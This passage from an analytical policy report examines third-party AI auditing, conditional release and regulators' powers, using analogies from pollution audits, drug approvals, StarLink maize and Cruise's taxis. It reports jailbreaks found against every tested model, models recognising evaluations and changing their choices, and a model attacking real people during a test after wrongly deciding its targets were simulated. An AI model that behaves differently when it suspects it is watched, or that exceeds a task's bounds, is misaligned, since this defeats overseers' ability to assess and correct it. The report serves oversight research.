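- Who pays? A tester that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to go easy on the developer.
- What access does the tester get? Someone with only the public version of a model can't find out what it would do without its safeguards.
- Who decides what to publish? A developer with a veto can bury a bad result.
- Does anybody recheck the work? If not, a careless tester and a careful one look the same from outside.

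Outside testers often have either extensive access to a model or the freedom to publish, but not both. University researchers can usually publish what they like, but they rarely have access to more than the public version of a model. CAISI's staff can use versions with the safeguards removed, but officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing.

### Changing who picks and pays the auditor

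Some of the best evidence on these questions comes from factories in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment that the researchers ran with the state pollution regulator in Gujarat.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required many of its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, with pollution readings from three visits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator certified auditors and could decertify any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running.

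Plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently reported some readings they had not taken. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely looked at them.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system that differed in four ways:

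1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's own.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the colleges' more closely earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

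Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants still under the old system. The auditors there had no warning that anyone would check.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges' checks found 59% of plants over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention, compared with about a fifth of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

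The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the reduction didn't come from attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the drop was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. Part of the difference between the groups came from a few extremely high readings in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

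Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, probably because of how the regulator responded to violations. When a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, officials threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases. When it was more than ten times the limit, they did so in over 70%. Honest audits therefore changed little for plants slightly over the limit.

Duflo and colleagues can't tell which of the four changes worked, since every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor can take a higher fee and still misreport if nobody rechecks the readings, and rechecks alone would still leave plants free to hire auditors known for leniency.

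### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

The finding about incentives probably applies to AI auditors too. Auditors in Gujarat filed false reports for the plants that hired them, even though they could lose their certification. An official who hears that an AI auditor is accredited should therefore also ask who chose the auditor and who pays them.

The biggest difference is that Gujarat's auditors could have learned the truth for a few hundred dollars and often chose not to, while even honest AI testers often can't learn it yet. Better incentives discourage testers from hiding flaws but do much less to help them find flaws.

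An AI tester's conclusions are also harder to recheck than emissions measurements. Two laboratories that measure emissions from the same chimney should get similar numbers. A second AI tester can rerun a sample of prompts and compare the results, but two competent and honest testers could still disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, whereas AI has a handful of leading developers and few organisations that can test their systems well. Random assignment achieves little if only three auditors are qualified, and reassigning auditors every year makes little sense if they need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for cases like this.

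Paying auditors from a common fund would be easier to copy. Every large developer could pay into it, and someone else could set the fees. But the reports would still change little unless officials acted on them, as the plants slightly over the limit showed.

### How deep an audit goes

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that outsiders verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep access to non-public information for both tasks. (Miles Brundage also led the 2020 paper on verifiable claims.) Several contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and would gain from more auditing, though this work has also taught them the practical difficulties.

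Very little outside testing counts as an audit by that definition. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. They usually tested a model once, under a confidential contract, and companies often updated their systems later without inviting them back. Evaluators relied on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Few looked at how companies make safety decisions. Some developers' reports on new models mention outside testers without naming them, so nobody can ask those testers what they found.

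Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", using "assurance" in the accountants' sense.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safeguards switched on and off; some internal documents | Anything the company conceals; abilities that are hard to draw out |
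| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to the models' inner workings; samples of training and test logs; full safety cases; staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; internal messages about safety; the right to examine any decision | Very elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
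| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records of computing; surprise inspections; more than one audit team | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They name METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as one of the first audits to reach level 1. Levels 3 and 4 weren't feasible when they wrote, and they thought level 4 might be ready by late 2027 at the earliest.

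The cost estimates are very uncertain, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the biggest developers. For a company that spends $10 billion on AI, a $1 million audit would add 0.01% to that spending. Qualified auditors are scarce, and developers worry about exposing their secrets to outsiders. To protect those secrets, auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, much as buyers inspect sensitive records before a merger.

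The levels are useful because they require an auditor to state what a conclusion depends on. In one sample conclusion for level 1, the auditor reports that three weeks of testing through an API (a connection that lets other software use a model) found no sign that the system could reliably help with new cyberattacks. This tells readers how long the auditor tested the system and by what means. CAISI's reported verdict that Fable 5's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" included neither detail.

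The proposal also makes a good case for auditing companies rather than single models. An auditor could correctly find that a developer's best-known product is well protected while the developer uses a more dangerous model internally with few controls. Poor security around the audited model's weights could also make the safeguards the auditor tested irrelevant.

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues is weaker on payment, because only level 3 requires the money to come from somebody other than the audited company. Yet auditors at level 1 rely most heavily on the company's word, and separating payment needs no new technology, unlike much of level 3. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, rules that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly one, and a body to supervise auditors and revoke their accreditation. Gujarat's experience suggests that all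 of this should be done from the start.

### What government testers do before release

CAISI and UK AISI are fairly independent in who appoints and pays them, because a developer can't choose or dismiss their staff. Before a release, they measure a model's dangerous abilities and attack its safeguards, then tell the developer what they found. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the institute's findings as a way to strengthen safeguards in partnership with companies. According to Brundage and colleagues, the two bodies have found problems that developers fixed before release.

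This cooperation makes models safer, but it also makes the evidence harder to interpret, as the repair to Fable 5 did. After a repair, checking whether other holes remain requires new attacks and preferably new testers.

UK AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years and found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Since every model would fail a pass-or-fail test for jailbreaks, it is more informative to measure how long a jailbreak takes. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a case in which the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. Several hours of work may deter a casual attacker, but not a determined expert.

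The British report covers trends across the industry and deliberately makes no policy recommendations. It helps officials understand the technology but doesn't assess any particular release. Publication about individual models is less consistent. CAISI, for example, said nothing publicly about Fable 5 or GPT-5.6.

Both bodies also depend on developers for access, and competition between governments may make this worse. In 2026 the United States reportedly asked developers to let it test new models before Britain does. Testing first helps a government prepare its own defences, but if American testers take the full 30 days that the June order allows, a developer in a hurry may give British testers only a few days, or none.

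That would also be a loss for the US government, because a second team with different methods can catch what the first one missed. British officials also have less reason than American ones to care whether an American company launches on time. The two governments could avoid most of the problem by testing at the same time and comparing results only at the end.

### China's published pass marks

Chinese regulators, unlike American officials, have published pass marks for AI safety assessments. Under rules from 2023, a company must register any generative AI service that could influence public opinion with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the public. The application must include a safety assessment. The current national standard for these assessments, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

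The standard requires three banks of test questions:

- at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, on which at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable;
- at least 500 questions that the service should refuse, of which it must refuse at least 95%;
- at least 500 questions that it should answer, of which it may refuse no more than 5%.

The third bank is a good idea that other countries could borrow. The cap on wrong refusals stops companies from making a model look safe by having it refuse nearly everything. Anthropic, by contrast, didn't publish how often Fable 5's new classifier blocks harmless requests.

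These pass marks would not work for the dangers that worry American officials most. The 31 risks mainly concern the content of answers, such as political subversion, discrimination, breaches of privacy and copyright infringement. A failure rate of one in ten is a nuisance when the questions are about discrimination, but catastrophic when the requests are for help building a biological weapon. Passing the Chinese test is hardly any evidence that a model won't help with weapons requests that often.

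The company also writes its own question banks and can run the tests itself, so it could choose questions that its model handles well. Regulators reduce this problem by testing the service themselves before approving it, using questions the company hasn't seen. But they publish only the names of registered services, not their scores. A political censor and a safety tester may also disagree a good deal about which answers are acceptable.

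The James Madison Institute's complaint that registration has become a licence is fair. Still, a Chinese applicant can read the numbers it has to meet, whereas OpenAI had nothing comparable for GPT-5.6.

### Two checks in one American bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced by Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, would have outsiders check whether a company's safety plan is good and whether the company follows it. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the sponsors' explanation of the bill.

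| | Does the company follow its framework? | Are its framework and practices good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who checks | A competent third party with no financial stake in the developer | A verifier that the government has licensed |
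| Who chooses the checker | The developer | The developer, from among licensed verifiers |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Who gets the report first | The developer | The developer and the government at the same time |

Developers may pay for the yearly audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. In both cases the checker would get access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. Fines run up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues.

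The licensed verifier's report goes to the developer and officials at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before officials see it. The yearly audit lacks this protection. The bill is also unclear about how much of that audit officials would see. One clause gives them a redacted copy, while another requires developers to send the government an unredacted version of anything they redact.

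A new under secretary of commerce would license the verifiers. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report weaknesses, at least if they expect someone to discover any they leave out.

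Because catastrophes are rare, a lenient verifier could go unnoticed and keep its licence for years. The developer still chooses which verifier to hire, just as Gujarat's plants chose among certified auditors. The under secretary may order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, but the bill doesn't require random checks. Adding them would be simple, since the government could pick a few findings at random from every verifier each year and have a rival verifier repeat the work.

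The bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury that resulted from wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small testing firm might refuse the work, since a single lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster would ruin it. But the bill protects even reckless verifiers, while American contractors who recklessly sign false statements have no such protection. Verifiers would therefore have almost no incentive to be careful except the threat of losing their licence.

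Verifiers would also have to decide whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Testers can estimate how much a model would help an attacker, but it is a political question how many cured diseases would justify a 0.1% chance of a mass killing, and a technical firm hired by the developer is a strange choice to answer it.

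The bill's text is dated 22 July 2026, and Congress has not passed it. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Whether anyone can do the tests yet

Other proposals would have the federal government fund the testers and set up a central clearinghouse to collect and share their findings. Public funding would stop developers from controlling testers' income, much as the central fund did in Gujarat. The clearinghouse could warn other developers when a tester finds a jailbreak that works on several models. Neither measure would protect testers from political pressure, which CAISI's experience shows can also be a problem.

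A more basic objection to all these schemes is that reliable tests don't exist yet. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, concede much of this. Standard tests leak into the data that developers train on, so a model may have seen the questions. Some tests don't measure what they are supposed to. The result of a test attack on a model's safeguards depends on the attackers' skill. Critics can reasonably fear that a licence would give poor tests official approval and that developers would then work towards getting the licence.

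The objection is much stronger against judging whether safeguards are adequate than against checking whether a company does what it promised. An auditor needs no breakthrough in testing to find out whether the company ran the tests in its framework, whether anyone overruled the safety team, and whether the released model is the one staff tested. These checks could start soon, and the *FRONTIER Act* would introduce them one year after becoming law.

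Under the bill, the under secretary may license a verifier only after finding that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses are safe enough. If reliable tests don't exist, nobody can honestly meet that condition. The duty to hire a verifier begins no sooner than a year after the first licence, so it might never take effect. Meanwhile, the bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on outside audits of catastrophic risk. Congress could avoid this by allowing licences for narrower tasks, such as testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, and adding other tasks as methods improve.

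### What good tests leave out

Even a skilled and honest tester covers only the dangers that someone has listed. Under the American bill, for example, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that encouraged a hundred lonely users to harm themselves, one at a time, would fall outside that definition, so a good result under the bill would be no evidence of whether a chatbot poses this danger.

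A developer can also change a product without altering the model's files, for example by giving the model access to email, loosening a filter or rewriting its standing instructions. Officials who compared digital fingerprints would then confirm that the public has the model that CAISI tested, even if the system around it had become more dangerous. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true. They propose reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing major decisions when a company makes them, and monitoring a model's behaviour continuously.

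Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test, but an AI model may work out for itself that it is in one. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, covers this trend. In the institute's tests, a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 from before its release considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. (An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.)

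A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behavior, so the figure doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases. Anthropic has tried to measure how often the suspicion affects what the model does. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that awareness had shaped a choice Mythos 5.2 made, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

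That missing number can matter a lot. A model might break its rules in 1% of test runs when it suspects a test and in 6% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, testers will record an overall rate of 1.2%. In ordinary use, where it has less reason to suspect a test, the rate could be close to 6%. Testers could estimate the gap by running pairs of scenarios that differ only in how artificial they look, though they may struggle to write scenarios that the model doesn't suspect are tests.

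This problem affects some tests less than others. A separate classifier that screens requests cannot distinguish a tester's requests from a criminal's, so its block rate should be about the same for both. Tests of hacking ability are also fairly reliable, unless the model deliberately does badly. The problem is greatest for tests of how a model behaves when left to work alone.

Bad behaviour in such a test remains strong evidence, even if the model thought nothing was real. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's own hacking tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an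 attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model believed it was in a simulation.

If a model behaves badly when it suspects a test, officials therefore have reason to worry. They should give less weight to good behavior from such a model than from an older one that didn't notice it was being tested. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how auditing a model before release may become harder still. Officials will increasingly need records from real use to find out how a model behaves when it has no reason to suspect a test.

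## Release on conditions, and what happens when they are broken

Officials can get records from real use by granting conditional approval, which allows a product's release but makes the permission depend on later tests, reports or conduct. The public can use the product before the state has the proof or continued good conduct it requires.

Conditional release is difficult for the state because the company gets permission to release on the first day, while the state has to wait for the company to meet the conditions and then insist that it does.

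### Why the state's position weakens after release

Suppose a developer breaks a condition, and the breach exposes the public to an expected $50 million of harm. If officials withdraw the model in its first month, its users lose $5 million, because few of them have built anything on it. Two years later, hospitals and software companies rely on it, and a withdrawal would cost them $400 million. Officials who weigh these sums would withdraw the model in the first month but tolerate the breach two years later.

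The developer can do the same calculation. By the second year it has more to lose from a withdrawal but less reason to expect one. In the earlier condition, p × L > G, the penalty L has grown while p, the chance that officials discover a breach and punish it, has fallen towards zero.

A fine avoids this problem. Users lose almost nothing when one is imposed, so officials can use it as easily in the second year after release as in the first month.

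### Drugs that reach patients before the proof

The FDA has offered drug companies approval on conditions since 1992, when people with AIDS were dying while trials ran. A company normally has to show that its drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better. Under accelerated approval, it can instead show an earlier sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict such a benefit. The company must then verify the benefit in a confirmatory trial.

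By the end of 2021 the FDA had granted 278 of these approvals, according to a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general. Companies hadn't finished the confirmatory trials for 104 of them. Most of the 104 were still on schedule, but 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, and four of those were five to nearly twelve years late. From 2018 to 2021 the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

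Finished trials have often failed to show that a drug helps patients. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff, writing in the medical journal JAMA in 2024, followed 46 cancer approvals that the FDA had granted between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 29 had become regular approvals, 10 had been withdrawn and 7 were still undecided. Trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in only 20 of the 46 cases (43%).

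The FDA must therefore have converted at least nine approvals without that proof. Across its conversions, it often accepted evidence that a drug delayed tumour growth. Such a delay has some value to patients, and survival is hard to measure when people in the comparison group later switch to the drug. But it means the FDA sometimes accepted a second indirect sign instead of the proof it had been waiting for.

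A company that expects its trial to fail has a strong reason to run it slowly. If the drug earns $300 million a year, each year of delay is worth another $300 million.

Approval can also make the trial harder to run. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in February 2011. American women could then get it from their doctors, so few wanted to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo, and the company recruited most of its about 1,700 participants abroad. In 2019 the trial found no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in October 2020, but the maker asked for a hearing, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

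The FDA backed down over midodrine, a drug for people who faint when they stand up. It approved the drug in 1996 and proposed to withdraw it in August 2010, when proof that it worked was still missing. Patients and doctors protested, and within weeks the agency said the drug would stay available while companies gathered more data. The patients had a fair point, since many believed the drug worked and had nothing else to take. But the decision also showed the companies that the FDA might not carry out its threat.

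Congress changed the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. The FDA must specify the conditions of the trial, including a target completion date, no later than the day it approves the drug. The company must then report progress about every six months, and failing to pursue the trial diligently is now itself illegal. Congress also replaced the formal hearing that delayed Makena's withdrawal with a shorter procedure, in which the company can still meet senior officials and appeal in writing.

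Starting the trial before approval is probably the most valuable change, because the company can recruit patients before they can get the drug outside the trial. FDA cancer officials reported in 2022 that withdrawals took a median of 3.8 years when a confirmatory trial was already running at approval and 7.3 years when none was. Some of that gap may be because better-organised companies start their trials earlier. It is too soon to judge the reform as a whole, since many of the trials it covers are still running.

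### Maize that people were not supposed to eat

In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved StarLink, a genetically modified maize, only for animal feed and industrial uses. It did not approve StarLink for human food because the plants produced Cry9C, an insect-killing protein that broke down slowly in heat and in digestion tests, as some allergens do. The company behind StarLink, later part of Aventis, promised to keep it out of human food. The company was supposed to have farmers sign agreements and leave 660 feet between StarLink and other maize.

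Anyone with the right laboratory test could have checked whether the company was keeping this promise, but nobody had that job. In September 2000 a coalition of environmental and consumer groups announced that a laboratory had found StarLink DNA in supermarket taco shells. Food companies recalled more than 300 products.

Farmers had planted StarLink on only about 0.4% of American maize land. But wind carries maize pollen, and grain merchants mix the harvests of many farms. Some growers said nobody had told them about the restriction.

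Aventis gave up its registration that October and helped pay to buy back the crop. It later contributed to a $110 million settlement with farmers whose own maize had lost value. The economists Colin Carter and Aaron Smith estimated that the contamination lowered American maize prices by 6.8% for at least a year.

The harm the EPA worried about may never have happened. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tested blood from 17 people who had reported allergic reactions and found no sign that Cry9C was responsible, but 17 people are too few to rule out a rare allergy.

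Aventis lost a great deal, so a small penalty can't explain the breach. The company's promise depended on thousands of farmers and grain handlers it didn't control. The EPA seems to have reached the same conclusion, because in 2001 it said it would stop approving crops like this for animal feed alone.

The partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June 2026 relied on a similar condition, that only approved organisations could use the model. If each of 100 organisations had a 0.5% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one did so within a year would be about 39%. But Anthropic is better placed than Aventis was, because it can watch how customers use the model and close an account within minutes. Aventis couldn't take back maize that a merchant had already mixed with other grain.

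### Cruise's driverless taxis

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, needed permission from two Californian agencies to run its taxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided whether Cruise's cars could drive without anyone at the wheel, and the Public Utilities Commission decided whether Cruise could charge passengers. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while it investigated, and Cruise agreed.

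On 2 October a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, Cruise showed them video only up to the first stop and didn't mention the dragging. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play the full video to officials from several agencies, but connection problems had interfered. They also found that the employees hadn't described the dragging aloud and had hoped officials would learn of it from the video.

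The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency. It asked Cruise for the full video, received it on 13 October and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the danger to the public and the missing information.

Cruise's fines were small compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had put into the company. Cruise paid $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator over incomplete crash reports. It paid another $500,000 in an agreement with federal prosecutors over a false report, bringing the total to about $2.1 million.

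The suspension did Cruise far more damage. The company stopped running its driverless cars nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition, so the suspension was probably only part of the reason.

California could act within three weeks because few people depended on Cruise, which had a few hundred cars in a city with plenty of other ways to get around. A regulator would find it much harder to suspend a taxi company that carried half of San Francisco to work. In 2025 the DMV proposed rules that would let it limit a company's fleet size, operating area or speed, giving it options between an informal request and a full suspension.

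### Whether export-control law supports the June order

California's DMV had clear authority to suspend a permit it had issued. The US Commerce Department had issued no permit for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so it had to rely on a different source of authority when it acted on 12 June.

The department's letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown sets out. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence to export an item. The regulation applies when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia will obtain the item.

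Lawyers call this kind of notice an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips or chip-making equipment to China. Those letters restricted dealings with particular customers. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, a breadth Just Security called unprecedented.

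The restriction seems broader than the regulation supports. A rule about military intelligence in a few named countries might justify cutting off users in China, but it's less clear how it could justify cutting off a nurse in Toronto. Anthropic may have switched off American users too because it couldn't check nationalities, but that doesn't explain why the department included citizens of friendly countries.

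It is also somewhat unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt over the internet and gets a reply, while the model stays on a server. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether this could be a "release" of technology to a foreigner. A release inside the United States can count as an export to the foreigner's home country, which is how the letter could apply to foreigners living in America.

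Commerce's past statements suggest that using a model is not a release. Three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, said that remote access to software was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown reports that they were still on the department's website in June. In 2016 the department added that merely potential access to technology is not a release either. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power.

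The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. If a user can copy much of a model's ability this way, giving that user access begins to look like a transfer.

The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the export rules don't treat showing a foreigner that version as a release of the source code. The comparison is persuasive about what the existing rules mean, but it doesn't settle whether they are wise, because distillation may be much easier than reconstructing source code.

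The order had a stronger legal basis where it covered Anthropic employees who work directly with a model's weights. They have access to the technology itself, so the department could plausibly require a licence for foreign staff in those jobs. The essay also discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that a single answer from a model could be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and didn't name any such item.

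Other laws provide no better basis for the directive. The president's emergency economic powers cover some cloud services, but Congress excluded "informational materials" from them, and a model's answers may well count as such materials. The Harvard essay seems right to conclude that the legal backing for the directive "appears novel and uncertain".

One lawsuit has put the question before a court. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company that used Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order. Legion has employees in Canada. It argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

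No ruling in the case is publicly known. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which probably removed most of the reason for one. Legion could argue that the dispute is unresolved because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls in his letter of 30 June. But Congress exempted decisions under the Act from most of the ordinary law for challenging federal agencies, so Legion would have to show that the department had no power at all to impose the controls or had violated the Constitution.

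A power that might not survive in court is still a strong threat to a company that can't wait for a ruling. Anthropic switched its models off the same night, and a lawsuit could easily have outlasted the controls, which were in place for 18 days. But the threat may weaken if a company decides to fight. A developer that sees only an even chance of a court upholding the penalty will expect to lose half as much by breaking a condition as it would if the penalty were certain to stand.

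A permanent system of approvals would need a stronger legal basis. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that Congress would have to pass new legislation before an agency could approve or refuse AI releases, because courts expect clear authority for such important decisions. They think such a law would probably survive a free-speech challenge. Mayer Brown suggests that, in the meantime, the department could use its existing procedures to publish technical parameters for the models it is concerned about. Developers would then at least know which models the government might restrict.

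### What the EU's AI Office can do, and has done

The EU wrote its powers into law before it needed them. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the powers as a sequence:

1. The office can demand documents and information from a developer.
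2. If these aren't enough, or if its scientific advisers raise an alarm, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer has to give them access, which can include source code.
3. If it finds a breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk, it can require safeguards, restrict the model's availability, or have the model withdrawn or recalled.

The Commission can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, the same limit as for high-risk systems. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would be more than €9 billion. Christoph gives a limit of 1% for developers that withhold information or access, but Article 101 of the Act sets the limit at 3% for them too.

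A developer under scrutiny can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. The procedure is borrowed from competition law. Anthropic's promises of June 2026 would have been much stronger in this form, because officials could have fined the company for breaking one without taking Fable 5 away from its users. Christoph warns, however, that if the office settles for vague promises, developers will conclude that it is afraid of a confrontation.

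Developers also have procedural rights. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces a regulation, in force since 10 August, that covers how the Commission opens and closes a case, chooses experts and protects confidential material. A developer facing a fine can see the case file and answer the preliminary findings in writing, whereas Anthropic had no comparable rights when it received Lutnick's letter.

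The European Commission calls informal compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where dialogue isn't sufficient. The AI Office soon sent its first formal requests for information, on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. MLex reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one.

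The European Commission required developers of the most advanced models to answer questions about security, including how they would stop a person or an AI system from stealing a model. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how developers monitor models after release. A company that ignores a request receives a second one and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

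OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the hacking incidents of July. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). This is a rare public example of a regulator declining to rely on what AI developers chose to tell it. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal cases against the two companies could open that month, though the decision might slip into January (cited in Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

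Those cases would depend on whether the AI Act applies to incidents during testing, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers the incidents, which happened during tests. But the Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce systemic risks that stem from "development" as well as from use. A developer that already sells powerful models in Europe might therefore have to control what its unreleased ones do.

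Whether testing is exempt matters beyond these two companies. In September Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had also got into the systems of three companies during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). If testing is exempt, the EU can enforce conditions on models that the public uses but not on more capable ones that developers keep in-house.

Staffing is another weakness. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, about one for each company that received a request in August. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts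 enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, and the office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These could help a small team decide what to investigate.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

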